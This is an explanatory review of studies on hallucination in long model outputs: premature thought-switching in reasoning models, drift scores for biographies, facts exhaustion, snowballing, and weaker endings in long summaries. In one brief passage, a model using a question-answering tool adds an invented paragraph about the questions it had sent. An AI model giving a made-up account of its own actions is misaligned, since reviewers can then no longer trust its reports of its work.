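In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview correctly recognised that two equations resembled those of ellipses, and that setting them equal could lead to the solution. It left this idea after 411 tokens, moved through 24 more thoughts and ended with a guess at 7,681 tokens. Wang and colleagues measure the waste in a wrong answer as

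1 − T̂ / T

where T is the total number of tokens and T̂ is the number up to the end of the first correct thought. Here the result is 1 − 411 / 7,681, or about 95%. If no thought is correct, the score is zero, because the model had no good idea to abandon.

This score depends on knowing which thoughts were correct. Two other models were given the right answer and judged each thought, which counted as correct if either model was fully confident in it. By this standard, over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a check on 90 responses the method wrongly accepted about 18% of incorrect thoughts. If such mistakes were independent, the method would have an 87% chance of accepting at least one thought in an answer made up of ten incorrect ones.

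All the models switched more often on harder problems, which they are also more likely to get wrong. Frequent switching may therefore be a sign of a hard problem rather than the cause of the error.

Wang and colleagues tested the causal claim by making switches less likely. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, their software subtracted 3 from the raw scores of words such as "alternatively". At a temperature of 1, this divides the odds of such a word by about 20. Accuracy rose in every case, but not in proportion to the drop in switching:

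| Model and test | Accuracy | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond (science) | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

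The largest gain in accuracy came with the smallest reduction in switching words. That test was also the most similar to the one used to choose the settings, which ran the same model on AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than half as many switching words but gained only one percentage point. Premature switching probably causes some errors, but most of the switches in these responses seem to have done little harm.

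There is better evidence that a long, wandering response is a bad sign. Raoof and Dimakis proposed running a model several times on a problem and taking the shortest response. With eight attempts per problem, this raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2024 from 61.3% to 74.4%. Differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain the gain, since the method compares attempts at the same problem. However, it chooses responses by length and does not count switches.

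A reviewer who can see the reasoning can usefully check whether the final answer follows from any of the approaches tried. Leaving an approach that has reached a contradiction is good practice, but a series of unfinished attempts followed by an unexplained answer, as in the ellipse example, is more worrying. These results come from open models of 2024 and early 2025 working on problems with a single correct answer, so they may not apply to a current chatbot writing a report.

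### Telling a shift from a new subtopic

A long answer has to change subject at some point. A history of the Eiffel Tower can move from its construction to its use as a radio mast because both are part of the history the user asked for. Leaving out a heading or linking sentence makes the move harder to follow, but it is only clumsy writing. In one experiment, biographies that covered two topics were slightly more accurate than biographies of the same length that covered one.

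Foreign words also need to be checked against the request and the subject, since either may explain them. The Thai greeting belongs in an answer about travel in Thailand, as do Chinese characters in one that gives a poet's name in the original. A user who supplies a Chinese document may also get some Chinese in the answer.

Extra material can still be on topic. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) distinguish between additional, redundant and irrelevant information. If a user asks for the capital of France, a remark that Paris is a center of art and culture is additional. Their example of irrelevant information is an answer that correctly names Columbus and then mentions having read about American recipes.

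### How often answers go off topic

Poddar and colleagues marked up 500 answers from ten models by hand and classified about 18% of the content as irrelevant. Most of this content came from two families of small open models, Phi-3 and Llama-3, while the GPT models produced little of it. The category also included repeated patterns of tokens, so it is much broader than topic shifts.

Some of the models also seem to have had trouble stopping. On one set of questions, where the reference answers averaged 4 tokens, GPT-4o mini averaged about 23 and Phi-3-mini averaged 1,672, not far below the cut-off of about 2,000. The researchers had applied a repetition penalty of 1.2, which may have caused some of this extra text to move to new subjects instead of repeating itself. The questions were short and factual, so the 18% is a poor guide to reports or essays.

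Audits of search products use another definition. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) labels every statement in an answer as relevant or irrelevant to the question. The irrelevant ones are typically harmless opening or closing phrases such as "That's a great question!"

At the other extreme, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, did not observe any completely irrelevant statements in the biographies and descriptions of 100 to 500 words that they generated with GPT-4o. They said this to explain why they left out an automatic relevance filter, which earlier research had found to remove relevant facts by mistake, and did not base it on a systematic count. Spataru and colleagues also read biographies with high drift scores. They describe repetition, wholesale invention and plausible details attached to the wrong person,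 but no sudden jumps to another subject.

None of these studies counts topic shifts in answers of several thousand words from current leading models, so their rate is uncertain. In ordinary answers of a few hundred words, they appear to be rare in good models. Staying on topic is only weak evidence that an answer is sound, since the 500-word biographies from Zhao and colleagues stayed on topic and about 9.5% of their atomic facts were still unsupported.

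## Late invented details: biographies written from memory

Researchers often study late invented details in biographies because nearly every sentence contains a name, date or place that someone can look up. Spataru and colleagues used biographies to study the order in which true and false facts appear, and Zhao and colleagues used them to study what happens as an answer gets longer.

### Scoring the order of facts

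Spataru and colleagues gave LLaMa2-70B the opening words of an imaginary Wikipedia article on each of 500 people and let it continue for up to 500 tokens. Software then marked each atomic fact 1 if Wikipedia supported it and 0 if not.

The semantic drift score is calculated from these marks. For a biography of N facts and a split after the first k,

score(k) = ½ · (correct facts among the first k / k + incorrect facts among the rest / (N − k))

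The biography's score is the highest value across all splits, and the split with that value is the drift point. Requiring a minimum number of facts on each side of the split keeps a single fact at either end from deciding the result.

For example, ten facts might be marked 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, where 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect, and the split must leave at least two facts on each side. If the split comes after the fourth fact, all four facts before it are correct and five of the six after it are incorrect, so the score is (1 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.92. A split after the sixth fact gives the same score, and no other split scores higher.

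The marks 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 are in no particular order but score 0.62. The best split is after the third fact. Two of the first three facts are correct, and four of the last seven are incorrect. Spataru and colleagues expected a text without a clear division to score about 0.5, but choosing the best of several splits raises the score.

A high score therefore needs to be compared with the scores of the same marks in random order, to test whether it could be due to chance. Of the 252 ways to arrange five correct and five incorrect facts, only 10 (4%) score as high as the first example, while 168 (67%) score at least as high as the second.

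### How early drift begins

The 500 biographies had an average score of 0.78. To test whether chance could explain the high scores, Spataru and colleagues took the biographies that scored at least 0.75, about 40% of the total, and shuffled the marks of each one 1,000 times. The paper gives the average probability that a shuffled version scored as high or higher as below 0.02 in one place and below 0.02% in another. Even at the larger figure, chance is unlikely to explain most of these scores. The test did not cover the remaining biographies, so it provides no evidence that they drifted.

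The drift point often came near the start. In 37% of the biographies it fell within the first 10% of the facts, or the first four or five in a biography of average length. Fewer than 7% of the biographies contained ten correct facts before the first wrong one. Early drift points were still the most common when the researchers required more facts on each side of the split. With this model, anyone who checked only the ending would have missed many errors.

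The results also depended on how well known the person was. Biographies of obscure people either began with a few true facts and then drifted, or mixed true and false facts throughout. The mixed ones had low drift scores despite their errors, because the score measures the order of errors, not their number.

Other models had similar drift scores despite large differences in accuracy:

| Model | Factual precision | Average drift score |
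|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | 26% | 0.77 |
| LLaMa2-7B | 35% | 0.76 |
| LLaMa2-70B | 45% | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.78 |

Spataru and colleagues conclude that all of these models state correct facts first and incorrect ones later. This is plausible, but the chance test covered only LLaMa2-70B, and shuffled marks can also score well above 0.5.

### Three kinds of drift in a biography

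Spataru and colleagues read some of the high-scoring biographies and found at least three kinds of drift, though they do not report how common each is.

Repetition is the easiest warning sign to see. A biography of Suthida, the queen of Thailand, correctly says she was once a flight attendant. It then calls her a former actress, a former model and a former beauty queen, and then a former Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. Each repetition adds a false claim, so in this case the repetition does point to errors.

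In the second kind, the model starts with something general and true and invents the rest. The biography of the rugby league player Steve Cummins contains one correct fact, followed by an invented place in the Great Britain team and an invented career at four well-known clubs. The clubs exist, and the paragraph looks like any other sports biography.

The third kind is the hardest to notice. A long biography of the actor Matthew Perry ends by stating that he studied at the University of Southern California and belonged to the Sigma Chi fraternity. Perry had intended to enroll at that university. The wording about the fraternity appears on his father's Wikipedia page, and another man named Perry was a member. Searching for the surname with the university or the fraternity could therefore return results that seem to confirm the claim.

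### Stopping before the errors

If the later facts are mostly wrong, a shorter biography should be more accurate. Cutting each biography at its drift point raised factual precision from 44.6% to 81.7%, but left only about 10 of the original 44 facts.

Some of the gain comes from choosing the best cut with hindsight. In the unordered example above, cutting after the third fact raises precision from 50% to 67%, even though the text has no real drift.

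Spataru and colleagues also tried automatic rules for when to end the text that don't require knowing the facts. One rule ends it as soon as the end-of-text token is among the five or ten most probable next tokens. Another has the model write three more biographies of the same person and compares each sentence of the original with the most similar sentence in each of them. This rule ends the text once the mismatch has risen by a set percentage since the first sentence.

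| Stopping rule | Facts per biography | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 45% |
| Drift point (ideal) | 10 | 82% |
| End token among the top 5 | 14 | 58% |
| End token among the top 10 | 5 | 70% |
| Mismatch up by more than 50% | 13 | 68% |
| Mismatch up by more than 30% | 10 | 70% |

With 13 or 14 facts left, the comparison rule was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the end-token rule, but it required roughly ten times as much computation. It is based on the idea that facts a model has learned tend to stay the same across its answers, while invented details tend to vary. Across 4,516 sentences, accuracy tended to be lower where the answers differed more (a correlation of −0.41), but it had little connection with the model's own token probabilities. The comparison rule would still miss an error that the model makes every time.

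Accuracy can also be improved without cutting much. When the software generated five versions of each sentence and kept the one that best matched the other biographies, precision rose to 53% with 40 facts left. Letting the model send questions to a separate question-answering system did not help, partly because it sent unnecessary questions and could not handle wrong replies. Sometimes it added an invented paragraph about the questions it had sent.

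### GPT-4o at five lengths

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is far more accurate than LLaMa2-70B. Zhao and colleagues asked it for biographies of 183 people and varied only the requested length, from about 100 to 500 words. Their software checked each atomic fact against Wikipedia and, if it found no support there, against the results of one Google search.

Factual precision in the biographies was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus and the Palace of Versailles, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

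The average for a whole answer hides how accurate the added text is. Suppose that the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, and that facts are spread evenly through the text. The precision a of the other 400 words then follows from

(94.5 + 4a) / 5 = 90.5

which gives a = 89.5%. The added text therefore has an error rate of about 10.5%, nearly twice the 5.5% of the short biography.

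Under the same assumptions, precision is 89.9% in the second 100 words and about 89.4% in the last 300, so most of the decline comes straight after the opening. Another of the group's experiments, in which GPT-4o chose its own length, fits this pattern. Precision was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% over all the sentences after the first. These biographies seem to have an unusually accurate opening followed by a fairly steady error rate, rather than the gradual deterioration that the word "drift" suggests.

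A steady error rate still produces many errors in a long biography. Each biography in that experiment had about 60 atomic facts after the first sentence, so between five and six facts per biography were unsupported on average.

The exact size of the decline is somewhat uncertain. The checking software agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of 786 facts, so its error rate is larger than the difference in accuracy between short and long biographies. If its mistakes are equally common at every length, the downward trend is still real. But longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, and a single web search may fail to confirm an obscure detail that is true, which could account for part of the measured decline.

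### Why the added text is less accurate

One possible explanation is error propagation, in which a mistake leads to further mistakes because the model builds on what it has already written. Zhao and colleagues turned each biography into a series of zeros for supported facts and ones for unsupported facts. They then measured how strongly each value x was correlated with the value k places later:

rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

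The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero at greater distances. Results for GPT-3.5 were about the same, and a small Llama model had a correlation of 0.18 between neighbours.

A correlation of 0.1 is weak, but it still matters to a reviewer. If 10% of all facts are wrong, it means that about 19% of the facts right after a wrong one are also wrong, compared with 9% of those after a correct one, so the facts next to a known error are worth checking closely. This does not prove that the first error caused the second, because neighbouring atomic facts often come from the same sentence, and a single confused sentence can produce two wrong facts.

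To test whether early errors cause later ones, the researchers put an error into the first sentence and had GPT-4o continue the text. In their example, Harrison Ford's date of birth changes from July 13, 1942, to July 14, 1943. The inserted errors lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision across all the text after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

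In one of these biographies, the altered first sentence placed the radio host Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland. GPT-4o ignored the error and wrote, correctly, that his show was on a Cleveland station. The biography therefore contradicts itself within two sentences, which gives an attentive reader a chance to notice the error.

The experiment is limited because little in a biography depends on a date of birth. A mistake about someone's profession or identity might cause more errors in the rest of the text.

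In a test by Zhao and colleagues, up to about 450 words of earlier text made no real difference to accuracy, which counts against the explanation that accuracy suffers simply because the model has more text to take into account. They asked for biographies in two sections and measured only the second, which always covered the person's career in about 200 words. When the first section covered early life and grew from 100 to around 400 words, precision in the career section went from 92.5% to 92.3%. When it covered personal life and grew from about 150 to 450 words, precision went from 92.5% to 92.8%. The result cannot be extended to answers of many thousands of words.

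That leaves facts exhaustion, in which the model runs out of reliable knowledge on a subject and fills the rest of the answer with less certain claims. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write about a person's early life and career in separate 400-word answers. They compared these with two 400-word answers that covered both topics in 200 words each, one in each order. Both conditions had the same total length and the same number of words on each topic, so they differed only in how much the model had to write about one topic within a single answer.

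Answers with two topics were more accurate for every pair of topics, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. Precision rose from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career, and from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life.

Of the three explanations, facts exhaustion has the best support. The evidence is indirect because nobody outside OpenAI can examine the information stored in GPT-4o, which may have included reliable facts that the model did not use. The choice of topic also matters a lot. Precision for 400 words on early life or personal life was well below the 90.5% for a 500-word general biography. Requesting a lot of text on a poorly documented part of someone's life is riskier than requesting a longer text about their whole life.

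### The snowballing claim

An older account gives errors a larger role. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues used the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model makes a wrong claim and then justifies it with further false statements. Zhao and colleagues point out that this research dealt with short question answering. The difference in task may explain much of the disagreement. If an answer opens with a wrong verdict, any explanation that supports it is likely to be false too, but a sentence that follows a wrong birth date can still be true.

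Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) report more recent support for snowballing in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They tested 16 open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 600 requests that each asked for five related facts. The models got the first requested fact right 51.3% of the time and the fifth only 30.1%.

Errors also came in runs. A model was right 45% of the time directly after a correct fact and 57% after four correct facts in a row. It was right 30% of the time directly after a wrong fact and 24% after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as confirming snowballing.

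However, similar runs would appear even if no error influenced another. Half of the topics in the test came from the most viewed pages on Wikipedia and half from the least viewed. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on easy topics and 20% on hard ones, independently of what it has already written. A wrong fact is then evidence that the topic is hard, and a run of wrong facts is stronger evidence. The chance that the next fact is correct would then be 50% after one correct fact, about 60% after four correct facts, 33% after one wrong fact and about 24% after three wrong facts. These values are close to the measured ones, although the calculation includes no snowballing.

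The decline from the first fact to the fifth has a similar weakness as evidence, because another model, o3-mini-high, wrote the five questions from a Wikipedia article and may have begun with the best-known facts. Still, almost all the models did better when they answered the same questions one at a time, so combining several questions in one request seems to make the answers somewhat worse.

Zhao and colleagues altered a fact and watched what followed, which is a more direct test of whether one error leads to others than counting runs of errors. This snowballing is at most a minor cause of inaccuracy in biographies by GPT-4o, but small models may be more vulnerable to it.

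Errors do not always increase toward the end of an answer, either. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) mentions earlier reports of such an increase but finds no systematic pattern in its own collection of model outputs. Most of its outputs contain 12 claims or fewer, so the finding does not rule out such an increase in long answers.

*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that three models that describe pictures mentioned objects that were not in the picture more often later in their descriptions. The paper suggests that the cause is context, not length itself. In the biographies by GPT-4o, however, earlier text had almost no effect. The two results may not conflict, because an image description has to match one particular picture.

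### What an invented detail looks like

The invented details in these studies are usually specific and ordinary. When asked for 100 words about the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he was Chief Justice of the High Court of Andhra Pradesh from February 2010 to October 2011. In the 200-word version, it wrongly wrote that he rose to that position in 2009. The sentence with the wrong year reads as fluently and confidently as the others, so a reader can catch the error only by comparing it with another source or with the shorter answer.

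Padding is easier to recognise. In a 400-word answer about the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan, GPT-4o describes Southern California as vibrant and culturally rich, and says growing up there exposed him to the entertainment industry from a young age. In the version with two topics, which had only 200 words for his early life, it simply states that he grew up in Southern California. The longer sentence could describe almost any actor from the region. Such sentences aren't necessarily false, but they suggest the model has little specific information left.

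A model can also attach a false detail to a genuine reference. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cited SimpleQA, a real collection of test questions, and described it as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. To catch the mistake, a reader has to find the relevant passage, not just confirm that the paper exists.

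In programming, the equivalent is the name of a software package that does not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned were invented. The best model in a 2024 study also had a rate of 3.6%, so there had been little progress. The answers tested were not long, but they show that newer models still produce convincing names for things that do not exist. A programmer can at least check a package name easily by looking it up in the official list.

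### Is a long answer more likely to be wrong?

A long answer is more likely than a short one to contain at least one error, even if its individual facts are just as reliable. If each fact independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 facts has a 40% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 60 facts has a 95% chance. Length therefore predicts whether an answer contains an error much better than it predicts whether a particular statement is false. The best figures on how length affects the reliability of individual statements are for GPT-4o, whose error rate rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500.

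Research on length as a warning sign mostly classifies whole answers. The usual measure is the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is longer than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), answer length predicted hallucinations with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.73 for two small open models on three sets of short factual questions. This was comparable to some much more complicated detection methods. Refusals to answer counted as hallucinations, as well as false statements, so part of the signal came from refusals if they tended to be longer than direct answers.

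Length was a stronger warning sign in a medical test, but the result is less useful than it looks. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) collected 15,408 answers about chest X-rays from six models, including GPT-5.1, and counted both invented and missed findings as errors. Answers with an error averaged 1,297 characters, and answers without one averaged 402. Length predicted errors with an AUC of 0.78. Flagging every answer of at least 745 characters caught 69% of the answers with errors and wrongly flagged 11% of those without.

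However, the data mixed three kinds of request. Yes-or-no questions led to short answers with relatively few errors, while requests for a full description or a diagnosis led to long answers that nearly always had at least one. Much of the link between length and errors therefore came from the type of question. Within the yes-or-no questions, length predicted errors slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.45. Within the open descriptions, the AUC was 0.65.

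For diagnosis it was 0.79, but much of that is explained by one unusual system, BiomedCLIP, which only matches images to a fixed list of findings and so always gives very short output. Wang and Li's error rates imply that it supplied about two thirds of the error-free answers to the diagnosis request. The other five models averaged more than 1,200 characters for open descriptions, so a threshold of 745 would flag most of their reports, leaving a reviewer nearly as much to check as before.

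Asking for a particular length can also change what a model writes about. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a request for a structured answer of 256 tokens lowered the hallucination rate from 84% to 12% in one chat-style model and from 73% to 15% in another. A base model, which does not follow such instructions, stayed above 90%. The whole drop should not be credited to better accuracy per fact. The request changed the structure as well as the length, and if one false statement is enough to classify a response as a hallucination, making fewer statements lowers the rate even when accuracy per fact stays the same.

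An answer's length is a better guide to how much checking it needs than to where its errors are. An answer is most suspicious when it is long relative to what anyone is likely to know about the subject. A model writing a 500-word biography of a little-known judge probably has far less reliable material than it would for a president's biography of the same length.

### Newer models and web search

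On well-documented subjects, newer models make few errors even without web access. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of around 1% for its GPT-5 models on LongFact, a set of requests for long factual answers, according to Fan and colleagues. In the length experiment, GPT-4o had an error rate of 2% to 3% on non-biographical subjects, which came from a related collection.

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because tests of this kind had become too easy. It contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and many of them require knowledge that is rare in training data. Another model then asks follow-up questions based on the conversation. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and a claim counts as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it.

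In HalluHard, web search roughly halved the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, from about 60% to about 30%, which still left many unsupported claims. These rates are not comparable to the 9.5% for GPT-4o's biographies, because HalluHard used deliberately difficult questions and counted a true statement with a bad citation as an error.

In many of the remaining errors, as in the one about SimpleQA, the source was real but did not contain the content attributed to it. Web search should relieve facts exhaustion by giving a model more facts, but the model can still misreport what it finds. The errors also increased in later turns of a conversation. Fan and colleagues attribute this to earlier mistakes carrying over, which Zhao and colleagues hardly saw within single biographies. A follow-up question may build directly on a false claim in the previous answer, whereas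 the next sentence of a biography can usually move on to something else.

Checking claims against their sources by hand is slow. In one part of the study, two postgraduate students needed about 10 hours to check 10 answers about research papers, which contained just over 120 claims. They agreed on whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases.

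## Errors near the end of long summaries

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how faithfulness changes over the course of a summary. In most of their tests, the last fifth scored lowest. Running out of facts should matter less here than in a biography written from memory, because the model is given the document it summarises.

### Scoring a summary in five parts

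The study covered three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The main source texts came from Wikipedia and ranged from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Each model wrote short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the source's length. For the longest sources, the requested length was 1,600 to 2,000 words. The models often stopped well before the requested length. For 7,000-token sources, the requested minimum was 1,400 words, but the models' average lengths ranged from 751 words (Qwen) to 925 (GPT-4o mini).

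With longer sources, the models also frequently fell into loops, repeating sentences or whole paragraphs. Yang and colleagues removed these summaries before scoring the rest, so the decline they measured occurred in texts without obvious loops. A lack of repetition therefore does not show that the ending is sound.

To score a summary, one model split each sentence into atomic facts. A second model compared each fact a with every segment d of the source and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well that segment supported it. The fact kept its best result:

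score(a) = max over all d of support(a, d)

Yang and colleagues then divided each summary into five parts of equal length and averaged the scores in each part, which gives f₁ to f₅. Their measure of a weak ending, which they call sensitivity, is the gap between the first four parts and the last:

sensitivity = (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄) / 4 − f₅

They express it in percentage points, and a positive value means that the ending is less faithful than the rest.

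For sources of 8,000 tokens, the paper's main results give Llama 3.1 8B scores of 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61 for successive fifths of the summary. The last score is 10.8 points below the average of the first four. The main results probably name the wrong model, because the appendix assigns exactly these scores to GPT-4o mini. It gives Llama 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.67, a gap of 9 points, and another appendix table repeats those Llama figures. Both sets of scores are lowest at the end, but the first declines through most of the summary, while the second stays fairly level until the last fifth. In GPT-4o's biographies, by contrast, most of the decline came straight after the opening.

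### Mistral and other exceptions

Yang and colleagues conclude that weak endings become more severe in long summaries. Their appendix supports this for only two of the four models. Averaging the gap over the eight source lengths gives these figures, in percentage points:

| Model | Short summaries | Long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
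| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

An average over a fifth of a long summary may hide a sharp drop in the last few sentences. Yang and colleagues plotted the scores by sentence number. The scores kept falling as the long summaries went on, and for sources of 8,000 tokens they dropped below 0.6 by about the 45th sentence.

Mistral is the clearest exception. In its long summaries, the first fifth scored lowest or tied for lowest at five of the eight source lengths, and the last fifth scored lowest at only two. But in its short summaries, the last fifth scored lowest at seven of the eight lengths.

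The pattern also appeared when Llama summarised scientific papers, medical papers and government reports instead of Wikipedia. Its long summaries had a positive gap for every type of text at every length. The last fifth scored lowest, or tied for lowest, in 27 of the 32 combinations. In the other five, the first fifth did, so even a model that usually has weak endings can make most of its mistakes elsewhere.

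### Why the ending might be weaker

Yang and colleagues compared Llama's summaries of news articles with human-written ones to test whether summaries become less faithful toward the end because they usually put the main points first and minor ones later. The faithfulness of the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, while that of Llama's fell below 0.6 in the final part. The order of points is therefore unlikely to fully explain Llama's decline, although the comparison covers only one model and one collection of articles.

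Part of the drop could come from the scoring method. Suppose one passage in a source says that a railway opened in 1902, and another says that the town's population doubled between 1900 and 1910. A summary might end with "The population doubled in the decade when the railway opened," which follows from the two passages together but could get a low score because neither supports it alone. The ending "The railway doubled the population" would deserve a low score, because the source does not claim that one event caused the other. If models often end with general conclusions that need several passages to support them, the method will make their endings look somewhat worse than they are.

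Yang and colleagues favor the explanation that the model may give more attention to its own text and less to the source as the summary grows. They divided the source and summary into blocks of 100 tokens and averaged the attention weights between each block and the summary's first, middle and last sentences. In Llama, the weights for the last sentence were nearly four times as high as for the other two. In Mistral, which had no consistent drop in its long summaries, the weights were similar for all three.

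Some attention has to shift toward the summary, because there is no summary when the model begins. If a model spread its attention evenly over a source of 8,000 tokens and the summary so far, a summary of 1,000 tokens would receive none of it at the start and 11% at the end. The detailed comparison also covers only two models, which differ in many other ways. It shows a correlation, and Mistral's weak endings in short summaries don't fit that correlation well. A stronger test would be to change the attention weights directly and check whether the errors move.

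### Image descriptions with earlier errors

Research on image descriptions has come closer to such a test by changing what the model has to describe. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* uses three small models that tend to mention nonexistent objects late in a description. In one experiment, the researchers cropped each of 50 photographs to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another, they gave the model two sentences about the picture and asked for other details. Both changes made the invented objects appear earlier.

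The researchers then varied how much of the picture the request described, while keeping every request at four sentences. The more it described, the earlier the model began inventing details. They reason that a cropped picture contains fewer recognisable objects, and a request that already mentions the obvious ones leaves fewer to add, so the model reaches doubtful objects sooner. This is similar to facts exhaustion and suggests that late errors in a description depend on how much reliable material is left rather than on position itself.

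The explanation may not apply to summaries, since an 8,000-token source usually contains far more than a 900-word summary can use. If it does apply, a follow-up request such as "What else does the document say?" could produce errors starting in the first sentence of the reply, because the first answer has already used the easy material.

Asking again does not reliably expose these inventions. The researchers gave the models five different requests about each picture. Only about 30% of the mentions of invented objects were of objects that appeared in just one of the five answers. The rest were of objects that appeared in at least two, so a reader who compared two answers could easily find the same invented object in both.

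### Summarising in chunks

Yang and colleagues tried four ways to improve Llama's summaries of 7,000-token sources. BooookScore splits the source into 2,048-token chunks, summarizes each one and merges the results. MInference processes long inputs faster by calculating only some of the attention weights. LongWriter is a version of Llama trained to write long texts. AdaCAD adjusts the choice of each token to favor the supplied text when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

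| Method | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last | Gap (points) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 10.3 | 0.72 |
| BooookScore (chunks) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| MInference | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 7.0 | 0.75 |
| LongWriter | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 6.5 | 0.75 |
| AdaCAD | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 15.8 | 0.77 |

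Chunking nearly closed the gap and had the best score in the last fifth. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it avoids the underlying problem, since the model never has to write a long summary directly from a long source. Anyone can do something similar by asking for a separate summary of each section. This also makes checking easier, because the support for each statement should be in the section being summarized. But a model working on one section at a time may miss connections between sections.

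A summary with a small gap isn't always more accurate. AdaCAD had the same average as chunking but the largest gap, because it improved the first four fifths and left the last unchanged. LongWriter's gap is smaller than Llama's partly because its fourth fifth scored so poorly. LongWriter also wrote 3,291 words on average, about four times as many as Llama alone. The scores for Llama alone differ by up to 0.04 in each fifth from those reported elsewhere in the paper for the same source length, so small differences in this table mean little.

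AdaCAD's result is some evidence against the attention explanation. If the ending is weak because the model neglects the source, a method that favors the source should help most at the end, but AdaCAD had no effect there. The result is not decisive, because AdaCAD changes which tokens are chosen and not the attention weights.

### How many errors the last fifth contains

A reviewer who knows about weak endings might be tempted to check only the last part of a summary. To estimate how many errors this would find, suppose that each fifth contains 100 atomic facts and that a score of 0.61 means that the source supports 61 of them. For the scores of 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61, the numbers of unsupported facts are then 24, 30, 28, 31 and 39, or 152 in total. The share in the last fifth is

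39 / 152 ≈ 26%

About a quarter of the errors were in the last fifth of the summaries, compared with 20% if they were spread evenly. A reviewer who checked the last fifth perfectly and read nothing else would miss about three quarters of the errors. The appendix figures for Llama are similar, with 33 of 129 errors in the last fifth.

This calculation is approximate. The scores are average degrees of support, not counts, and the fifths may contain different numbers of facts. The scoring also seems strict. Yang and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 86.8% for Llama's long summaries of 8,000-token sources with a different method, which uses GPT-4 to check each sentence, compared with an average score of about 0.74 here. If the stricter method wrongly rejects the same number of sound facts in every fifth, the real errors are more concentrated at the end than they appear here. Lowering all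 five of Llama's error rates by 12.6 points, to match the other method's average, raises the last fifth's share of the errors to about 31%, which still leaves more than two thirds of them elsewhere.

Being in the last fifth of a summary is a poor warning sign that a fact is unsupported. On the first set of scores, the hit rate is 26% and the false alarm rate is 18% (61 of the 348 supported facts are in the last fifth). Facts there are about 1.4 times as likely to be unsupported as facts in the rest of the summary.

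Position was also a weak guide to errors in the image descriptions. Over the whole text, it separated invented objects from real ones moderately well, with an AUC of about 0.71. But when the researchers set the threshold late enough to flag only 5% of the real objects, they caught between 4% and 12% of the invented ones, compared with the 5% that random flagging would catch.

### Newer models

Yang and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and did not compare models of different sizes. A leading model of 2026 could have a smaller drop at the end, or none. The pattern has some support in another kind of summary. Yang and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those in *From Single to Multi*, where Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied summaries that combine several documents.

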